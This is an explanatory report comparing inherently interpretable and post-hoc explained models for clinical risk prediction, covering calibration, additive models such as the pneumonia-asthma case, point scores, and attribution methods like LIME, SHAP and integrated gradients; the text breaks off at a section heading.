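# Inherently interpretable and post-hoc explained models for clinical risk prediction: what each gives a clinician

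## Risk prediction from patient records and four ways to build a model

A clinical risk model takes information about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has, or will develop, a stated condition or outcome. Some models are short formulas that a doctor can work out on paper, while others are neural networks that process years of hospital notes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls a model diagnostic if it concerns a condition that may already be present and prognostic if it concerns one that may develop later. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) uses "risk prediction" only for prognostic models, but says the boundary is blurred in medical imaging. The boundary is also blurred in intensive care, where a patient may be in the early stages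 of an unrecognized disease, so "risk prediction" covers both kinds here.

Clinicians use the predicted probability to inform a decision. Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumor is to be malignant. Surgeons who choose the more extensive operation at any estimate of 10% or above accept up to nine such operations on benign tumors for every one on a malignant tumor. Clinicians from different countries have proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgment, and the model supplies only the probability to compare with it.

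*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a national survey that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or likely course. The paper adds that predictive tools often rely on structured data, meaning the laboratory values, vital signs and codes stored in labeled fields of the record. Much of what clinicians know about a patient is in the notes instead.

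### Why the notes matter and why nobody reads them all

Free text includes admission and progress notes, nursing notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. The obvious structured substitute is diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *Prospects for AI clinical summarization to reduce the burden* describes these codes as often wrong and rates the narrative as more valuable for patients with chronic illness. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* that codes appear at the end of a hospital stay, so they do not show on which day the diagnosis became clear. Anyone training a model needs that day, because a note written after it may state the diagnosis. This problem is called leakage, which means that the input contains information that would not be available when the prediction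 is needed.

Clinicians also need old notes, especially when they first meet a patient. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already in patients' charts at about 731,000 emergency visits to one US health system. The median patient arrived with 5 notes totalling about 1,700 words in 2006. By 2022, the median had risen to 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. For patients who went on to intensive or intermediate care, the median was 75,654 words. These figures exclude laboratory and radiology reports.

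The time available has not grown to match. *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) used audit logs from three emergency departments in another US hospital system. Over 35,187 encounters, the senior physician in charge spent a median of 1.05 minutes reviewing the record. At 250 words a minute, the median chart in the study by Patterson and colleagues would take almost four hours to read. The comparison is rough, since the hospitals differ and junior doctors also read charts, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. With fewer interruptions, the 29 physicians in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* still took 24 minutes on average to review the chart of a complex case.

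Individual notes have also become longer. The median outpatient note at one academic center grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, according to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. Software that drafts notes from recorded conversations has had mixed effects on note length so far. It lengthened notes in some of the studies reviewed in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, but shortened them by about 690 characters in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, where notes were typically around 10,000 characters long.

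A model that processes all the notes could therefore supply a probability and direct the clinician to the few lines that matter. McInerney and colleagues built their system mainly to find those lines, because they believe many diagnostic errors happen when relevant information is in the record but the clinician cannot get to it in time. Whether a model can direct a clinician to those lines depends on how much of its working a person can see.

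### An invented patient

This example compares the designs using one invented patient in intensive care. Each model predicts whether the patient will develop pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs that often occurs because the heart cannot pump out all the blood it receives from them. The patient's notes contain three relevant sentences.

- *The ejection fraction is low.* The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low value means a weak pump.
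- *Atrial fibrillation with a fast heart rate.* In atrial fibrillation the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting in rhythm. When the lower chambers also beat fast, they have little time to fill, and a weak heart copes badly with that.
- *The lungs are clear on yesterday's film.* The film is a chest X-ray, and clear lungs mean no visible fluid. This is good evidence about yesterday and weaker evidence about tomorrow.

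The first two sentences are evidence for edema and the last is evidence against it. The example is medically ordinary. A clinician working with McInerney and colleagues listed a low ejection fraction among the risk factors for pulmonary edema, and one of their annotators raised an estimate of that risk because of a passage about fast atrial fibrillation. The base rate is 20%, so one in five patients in this imaginary unit develops the condition. All numbers for this patient, here and later, are invented for illustration and should not be used in patient care.

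### Log-odds, AUROC and calibration

Before taking any account of the notes, a sensible model gives this patient 20%. The notes should then move the figure, and the question is on what scale. Adding percentages fails quickly, since three findings worth 30 points each would take the patient to 110%. The models described here add up their evidence as log-odds instead. For a probability p,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

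where ln is the natural logarithm. For the invented patient this is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 0.25 = −1.386. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower probabilities have negative values and higher ones positive values. To return from a log-odds value x to a probability, one computes 1 / (1 + e^−x), which always lies between 0 and 1.

Adding 1 on this scale multiplies the odds by about 2.72 whatever the patient's starting risk, but the change in probability depends on that starting risk. Evidence that adds 1 moves the invented patient from −1.386 to −0.386, or from 20% to about 40%. Evidence that subtracts 1 moves the same patient down to about 8%. For someone already at 90%, adding 1 raises the risk only to 96%. A reader therefore needs to know the starting point to convert a contribution of "+1" into a change in risk.

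Two measures describe how good the resulting probabilities are. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for ADNEX in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. If each of these 434 women is paired with each of the other 460, the model gave the higher probability to the woman with cancer in about 91% of the pairs.

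AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, however sick. The division would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 40% risk, about 40 in 100 have or develop the condition. Conversely, a model that gave every patient in the imaginary unit a 20% risk would be right on average but unable to tell patients apart, with an AUROC of 0.5. Good values on both measures are not enough to decide whether a hospital should use a model, because neither accounts for how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

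### What "interpretable" means

A model can rank patients well and be well calibrated but still be a black box, meaning that people cannot understand how it gets from input to prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible causes: the function is too complicated for anyone to follow, or its owner keeps it secret. Complexity is the relevant cause here. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, remains a black box even if its developer publishes every parameter.

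One response is to build an inherently interpretable model, which shows the reader the same quantities it uses to compute its prediction. Another is to train the black box anyway, then use a separate procedure to compute a post-hoc explanation of its prediction. Rudin argues for inherently interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

The difference matters because an explanation can sound right and be wrong about the model. Suppose a black box gives the invented patient a high risk, and a separate text generator adds that a low ejection fraction and fast atrial fibrillation are responsible. A cardiologist would find this reasonable, but the model may have responded mostly to a note template that the cardiac unit uses for its sickest patients. The template would then be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data without reflecting the patient's state. Jacovi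 and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case when someone has to act on it.

So asking clinicians whether an explanation looks sensible does not test its faithfulness, and better decisions do not prove it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would perform better, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Erasure is a more direct test. It removes the sentence that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. If removing the ejection fraction leaves the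 invented patient's risk unchanged, that is evidence against the explanation's faithfulness. Such tests rest on their own assumptions and can disagree with each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task, rather than call a method faithful or not.

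They also warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers once applied it to attention, the internal weights a language model uses to combine words, but later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights explain the model's output.

Authors mean different things by "interpretability". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that it can mean that a person can work through the whole model by hand, understand each of its parts, or know how its training algorithm behaves; it can also refer to post-hoc explanation. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use "interpretability" for the logic of the model as a whole and "explainability" for the reasons behind a single prediction. Mesinovic and colleagues use "explainability" as the broader term, which includes fairness and communication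 with patients, while Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two words as synonyms. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, object that whether a model is interpretable depends on who is using it. A short weighted sum is transparent on paper, but a doctor will learn nothing from it if its inputs are strings of numbers from inside a neural network.

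This report uses the term in a sense close to that of McInerney and colleagues, who call it "famously ambiguous" and ask for an explicit measure of what each piece of evidence contributes to the output. This modest requirement guarantees that the displayed quantities enter the calculation, but it does not cover how the model arrived at them or whether they are true of the patient.

### Four designs

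McInerney and colleagues divide risk models for free-text records into four designs, based on what comes between the notes and the prediction. The letters in the table come from their paper. Their experiments used MIMIC-III, part of the MIMIC family of public, de-identified hospital datasets from Boston.

| Design | Intermediate quantity | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| A. Direct prediction by a language model | None that a person can read | The probability |
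| B. Text pieces averaged by relevance weights | Passages copied from the notes | A non-negative weight for each passage |
| C. Logistic regression on inferred features | A number for each of a fixed list of questions | The answers, and one positive or negative coefficient per question, the same for every patient |
| D. Additive scoring of text snippets | Short passages that a language model copies or writes in response to set queries | Each snippet with its own positive or negative score |

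With design A, the clinician treating the invented patient gets only a percentage. Any reasons would have to come from a post-hoc explanation.

Design B gives each passage a relevance weight, a non-negative number that sets how much the passage counts in a weighted average. All three sentences about the patient might receive large weights. The clinician would learn that the clear film mattered, but not that it counted against edema, because the weights have no sign.

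In design C, a language model answers prewritten questions, such as "Does the patient have a low ejection fraction?" Each answer is an inferred feature. Logistic regression multiplies each answer by a fixed coefficient and adds the results on the log-odds scale. The clinician can see each answer beside its coefficient: yes for a low ejection fraction, yes for fast atrial fibrillation and no for fluid on the film. Findings that the questions don't cover do not appear.

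Design D is an additive model, which scores each input separately and then sums or averages the scores. Its inputs are evidence snippets, short passages offered as reasons for higher or lower risk. Ideally, the heart findings would receive positive scores and the clear film a negative one. Because the score depends on the wording, "severely reduced ejection fraction" can count for more than "mildly reduced ejection fraction", whereas a yes-or-no question would lose that distinction.

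McInerney and colleagues present the division as a trade-off between how much the intermediate quantity can express and how faithfully it accounts for the prediction. They rate design D, which they propose, as more flexible than C and more faithful than B, but they did not test it against a model of type B or C.

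## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Designs C and D both add up evidence as log-odds, which statisticians did with structured data long before language models existed. A case from pneumonia care shows what people can learn by reading such a sum. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for people who might catch something worse on a ward. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team nevertheless judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

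The reason came from a less accurate method in the same project that produced readable if-then rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Any doctor would find this backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where effective treatment brought their death rate below average. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

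A model trained on these records predicts death under the care that patients actually received, but the project's goal was to use the predictions to choose that care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had made the risk low. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers an unedited pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, which needs to know what happens to patients under usual care. He considers the same model in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

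The team inferred that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, since they were trained on the same kind of records. The team knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but worried about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the team could see and change the coefficient.

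### Additive models for structured data

Logistic regression gives each input a single coefficient, so the log-odds can only rise or fall in a straight line as the input increases. The 1990s team worked around this by having medical experts cut age into ten ranges and other measurements into similar bands. A generalized additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

log-odds = b + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

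Here x1 to xk are the patient's inputs, such as age or temperature, each f is a curve that converts one input into a contribution, and b is a constant. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Without the curves, b would give every patient the base rate. They build the curves from many small decision trees, adding each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The explainable boosting machine is a popular current version of this method.

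Separate curves cannot express an effect that depends on two inputs together. In the pneumonia data, cancer goes with the highest risk in the youngest adults, whereas among patients without cancer the risk rises with age. The extended model therefore adds terms for pairs of inputs:

log-odds = b + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

A reader can view each pair term as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues fit the single-feature curves first, then rank all possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining error. For pneumonia, they kept 10 of 1,035 pairs.

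They tested the method on one of the old pneumonia datasets, which had 46 inputs and 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 3,956 inputs, 195,901 training patients and 100,823 test patients. The two black boxes in the comparison, random forests and LogitBoost, each combine many decision trees.

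| Model | AUROC, pneumonia death | AUROC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUROC for pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost for readmission. The pneumonia results all lie within 0.015 of each other, and much of logistic regression's shortfall seems to come from the experts' ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave those ranges to the model with pairs, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. The table includes no neural network, but they put the old network's lead over logistic regression on this dataset at about 0.02, roughly the same as the lead of the model with pairs.

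### Reading a curve and editing it

The age curve contributes about −0.27 to the log-odds for everyone under 50, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. A base rate of 10.86% corresponds to log-odds of −2.105. If the other contributions sum to zero, an 86-year-old's total is −2.105 + 0.35 = −1.755, or a risk of about 15%, and a 40-year-old's is −2.375, or 8.5%.

Parts of the curve also need judgment to interpret. It jumps at 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. A second jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be noise. Above 100 the risk appears to drop, probably because the data contain few patients of that age.

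Other curves showed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range in which no patient had a recorded value. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as 0, as they did for 91% of patients. The model also gave a lower risk to patients without a blood urea nitrogen test, which assesses kidney function. Doctors probably don't order the test for patients who look well.

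The asthma term was negative, as it had been in the 1990s. A clinician can delete such a term or redraw it. If the term were −0.5, an invented value, an otherwise average patient with asthma would have a risk of 6.9%. Setting the term to zero would raise that to 10.9%, and setting it to +0.5 would raise it to 16.7%. Neither change would alter the other curves.

The model's other terms showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before editing either term. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the 1990s team had not known about the chest pain and heart disease patterns because the rule-based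 method had produced no rules about them. The fear of unseen patterns was justified, since the readable rules had revealed only part of the problem.

Editing the model means choosing a new value for asthma, but the records contain too few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment to show how high the untreated risk is. The edited model would be safer but would probably have a slightly worse AUROC on the test set, because the test set comes from the same records. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) considers adding an input for the care received and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. But the admission decision comes before that care, so someone would have to choose a value for the new input for every new patient.

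### What the curves leave uncertain

The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read, so Caruana and colleagues sort them by their contribution for one patient at a time. For a patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient visits ever (0.31), in the last 12 months (0.30), in the last 6 months (0.28) and in the last 3 months (0.21).

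These four inputs overlap, since a stay last month counts in all of them. A clinician can see from their sum of about 1.1 that frequent admissions matter a great deal for this patient. The split among the four is much less meaningful, because retraining the model without one of them would shift its share to the others. Overlap also complicates the asthma repair. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate inputs in the pneumonia model, and part of the misleading pattern may remain in their curves after someone deletes the asthma term.

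Two additive models can also produce different curves from the same data. When Caruana and colleagues fitted one with splines, which are smooth curves, it lost the details of the age curve. They thought those details were probably real, because the spline model's accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues by contrast that the shapes in explainable boosting machines and similar models are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against medical knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. On six datasets it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models, though usually less accurate than the best models whose pair terms can take any shape.

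Error bars help a reader decide which bumps in a curve to take seriously. Caruana and colleagues refitted their pneumonia model on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew bars one standard deviation either side of each curve. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of computation and has only a heuristic justification. Their method makes each curve a running average of trees instead of a sum. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the errors of such a curve approach a normal distribution as the data grow, which gives a formula for the width of a confidence band. The time needed to compute the band does not grow with the number of patients.

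Such a band shows only how far the curve would move if someone collected a new dataset in the same way and retrained the model. It doesn't protect against the asthma problem, because if hospitals keep sending asthma patients to intensive care, more data will only narrow the band around the same misleading value. The proof also assumes that the true relationship is additive. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal, though seeing them makes this tempting. A curve describes how deaths varied with an input in these records, given the other inputs, and doesn't predict what would happen if a doctor changed that input.

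### Point scores

Doctors already use a simpler kind of additive model, the point score. They check a few items, add the points and look up the risk. Rudin mentions that physicians have built hundreds of these scores, often by hand. One of her collaborators spent months on one, adding and removing items and rounding their weights.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM does this work by optimization. It restricts each item's points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and looks for the set that minimizes

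average prediction error + λ × (number of items with non-zero points)

The error is the one that logistic regression minimizes, and λ is the penalty for each item, so an item stays in the score only if it reduces the error by more than λ. Rudin's example predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using five items worth 1 or −1 point each. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, 2 means 73% and 3 means 88%, so each point adds 1 to the log-odds. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but Rudin finds that it tends to give less accurate scores.

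In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) build scores from single-split decision trees, adding together the trees that use the same cutoff. Their score for predicting hospitalization for heart failure gives 1.9 points for an ejection fraction below 50%, 1.1 for smoking, 0.4 for being male and 1.6 for being 70 or older. The points are logarithms of hazard ratios, which compare how fast an event occurs in two groups, so an ejection fraction below 50% multiplies the hospitalization rate by e^1.9, or nearly 7. A man with an ejection fraction below 50% has about ten times the rate of a woman with a normal one if they are otherwise alike. Like Caruana and colleagues, Georgantas and Richiardi caution that points are contributions to a score and that correlated inputs can affect them.

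On four yes-or-no prediction tasks, these scores had AUROCs 0.003 to 0.025 lower than XGBoost's, a widely used black-box model made of decision trees. They beat AutoScore, an older method for generating point scores, on all four tasks, using an average of 17 rules compared with AutoScore's 41. Ordinary logistic regression did slightly better than the new scores on three of the four tasks, so some of the loss comes from reducing the model to a short table.

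### Should accuracy or readability come first?

Rudin argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions and calls it a myth that they must be less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. A readable model can also improve predictions by helping people find and fix mistakes in the data. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, while correcting the data after reading the results improved performance significantly.

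Rudin also notes that users may have relevant information that a model leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Many judges may be unaware of this, but with a transparent model they could see the omission and adjust for it.

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory to test. It also complicates reading a model's curves, because if many models fit equally well, the one shown may be only one of several accounts of the same patients.

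Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. Rudin also accepts that some applications might need a black box, but had not come across such an application.

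The best-known reply is London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilizes mood, but they had evidence that both drugs worked. London would judge models the same way and calls a blanket preference for simpler ones "a lethal prejudice", because patients are harmed by the lost accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) disagrees with London, but cites a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

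Hatherley and colleagues answer that patients benefit only if clinicians use a model and respond well to its output. A model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a slightly more accurate one that they ignore. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, questions the comparison with drugs because a model's accuracy may not carry over to a hospital with different patients, cameras or labeling habits. Grote mentions models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy but relied partly on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes the middle view that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians work with a black box.

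The pneumonia case counts against London's position if "tested" means a good AUROC on old records. The neural network had a good AUROC, and the asthma pattern contributed to it. A randomized trial in which the model decided admissions could have exposed the error, but some patients might have died during it. London's position is more convincing if "tested" means shown to benefit patients, as the comparison with drugs implies, but few models have such evidence when a hospital first considers them.

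However, the case is weaker evidence for readable models than it first appears. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. If the model had exaggerated a risk that everyone expected, for example by giving cancer twice its proper weight, the curve would have looked reasonable and nobody would have questioned it.

### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

The choice matters less if the loss is small. In a relevant test, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) predicted death within a year for 50,356 heart transplant recipients in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*. They trained their models on transplants from 2000 to 2016 and tested them on those from 2020 to 2022, after the rules for allocating hearts had changed. The share of patients in intensive care before the transplant had risen from 30% to 55%,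 so the test shows how well the models perform when practice changes.

An explainable boosting machine reached an AUROC of 0.647 and a generalized additive model 0.645. The five models the study set out to replace, including a neural network, random forests and XGBoost, scored between 0.619 and 0.646. The additive models lost no accuracy, although no model predicted these deaths well. Pigot and colleagues also converted the black boxes into nomograms, charts for adding up points. A ten-item chart derived from the neural network showed no detectable difference in performance from the explainable boosting machine, which had 42 terms. Every model, including the interpretable ones, ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients, by 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC.

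In Koike's experiments, the accuracy gained from more flexible models depended on the task. On a diabetes dataset with 70,692 people, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.825, an explainable boosting machine with a separate curve for each input 0.829, and one that also modelled pairs of inputs 0.831. For predicting bicycle rentals, the typical error was 142 with a linear model, 100 with separate curves and 49 with pairs. Separate curves perform badly when the effect of one input depends heavily on another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise predicts that additive models will lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, but stay competitive on structured data, particularly small datasets.

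Broader comparisons suggest the same conclusion but do not prove it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) interpret an earlier comparison, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), as strong evidence against a general trade-off. Their own benchmark covers 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking of methods, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so a hospital would have to try several. The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it cannot show how far they fall behind black boxes.

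The models in all these studies start from named inputs such as age, creatinine or ejection fraction. Clinical notes are free text, so a person or another model must first turn them into inputs that people can recognize. That step can lose information or introduce errors before an additive model runs.

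## Explanations computed after training: six methods tested on hospital data

A hospital can avoid that step by giving the record to a black box and computing an explanation after each prediction. Most of these explanations are attributions, lists that assign each input a number for its share of the prediction. An attribution can look exactly like the contributions in an additive model, but the black box never used those numbers to make its prediction. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attribution methods on hospital data and found that three sometimes did worse than highlighting inputs at random.

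To see how such methods work, suppose a black box predicts pulmonary edema from the invented patient's notes. The example uses only the two heart findings and leaves out the chest film to keep the arithmetic short.

| Findings in the notes | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Low ejection fraction only | 30% |
| Fast atrial fibrillation only | 25% |
| Both | 45% |

The findings add 10 and 5 points separately but 25 points together. The extra 10 points are an interaction, which the model adds only when both findings are present. An attribution has to divide all 25 points between the two findings.

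### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME works with any model because it only needs to run it. To explain a prediction from text, it takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
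4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the black box's output from the words present. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output and π(z) is the weight of the copy. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short.

If LIME removes whole findings instead of words, the invented patient has only the four versions in the table. If each removed finding halves a version's weight, the fit gives the low ejection fraction 16.7 points and atrial fibrillation 11.7. These total about 28, although the two findings together raised the risk by only 25. With equal weights, the credits would be 15 and 10. So the explanation depends on the chosen weighting, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that it also varies with how LIME generates its samples.

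Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

A rough explanation can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who saw this would know that the accuracy came partly from header text unrelated to either subject.

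### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. One adds the inputs in some order, notes how much each changes the prediction on arrival, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For input i among n inputs, the credit is

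φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The factor with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The invented patient has two findings and therefore two orders. If the low ejection fraction comes first, it adds 10 points and atrial fibrillation then adds 15. If atrial fibrillation comes first, it adds 5 points and the low ejection fraction adds 20. The credits are

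- low ejection fraction: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points
- atrial fibrillation: (15 + 5) / 2 = 10 points

They add up to 25, as they should, but they don't show the interaction separately, because 5 points of it are added to each finding's value. A clinician who reads "+15" might conclude that the low ejection fraction alone would put the patient at 35%, when the model would give 30%. A different model, with risks of 35% and 30% for the single findings and 45% for both, has no interaction on this scale and would get the same explanation. The interaction would remain on the log-odds scale, where adding the separate effects gives only about 36% for both findings. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar point out more generally, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, that inputs often act jointly and that importance scores do not directly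 show this.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only credits of this additive kind that meet three conditions. First, the credits and the baseline must add up to the prediction. Second, an absent input must get zero credit. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its credit must not fall. The theorem establishes how to divide a prediction into one number per input, but not whether those numbers summarize it adequately.

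Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. Kernel SHAP, the version that Fan and colleagues tested, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but it weights the combinations so that the linear model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

Most models cannot make a prediction when arbitrary inputs are missing, so SHAP has to fill in the inputs it removes. A common shortcut is to draw the missing values from other patients as if the inputs were independent. With the readmission model described earlier, this could produce a record with three hospital stays in the last 3 months and none in the last 12, and the credits would then depend partly on predictions for impossible records like this one.

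For a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP credit is the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For an ordinary logistic regression, SHAP therefore adds no information on the log-odds scale beyond what the coefficients already show.

### Integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP treat the model as sealed. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, uses the inside of a neural network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. The method starts from a baseline input that stands for "no information", moves in a straight line to the patient's actual input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

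IG_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) / ∂x_i ] dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the patient's input, x⁰ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a set of points. Fan and colleagues used 50 in their tests. For text, the baseline can replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros. The credits add up to F(x) − F(x⁰), a property called completeness.

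For the invented patient, a is the low ejection fraction and b is atrial fibrillation, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If the network computes the risk in percent as 20 + 10a + 5b + 10ab, integrated gradients gives credits of 15 and 10, the same as SHAP. If the last term were 10a²b, the network would make the same predictions for all four combinations of present and absent findings, but the credits would be 16.7 and 8.3. The difference comes entirely from points on the line where each finding is partly present, which never occurs in a patient's record.

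Defenders of integrated gradients cite a proof that it is the only method with a particular set of desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of attribution and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

### Gradient-weighted attention and two other methods

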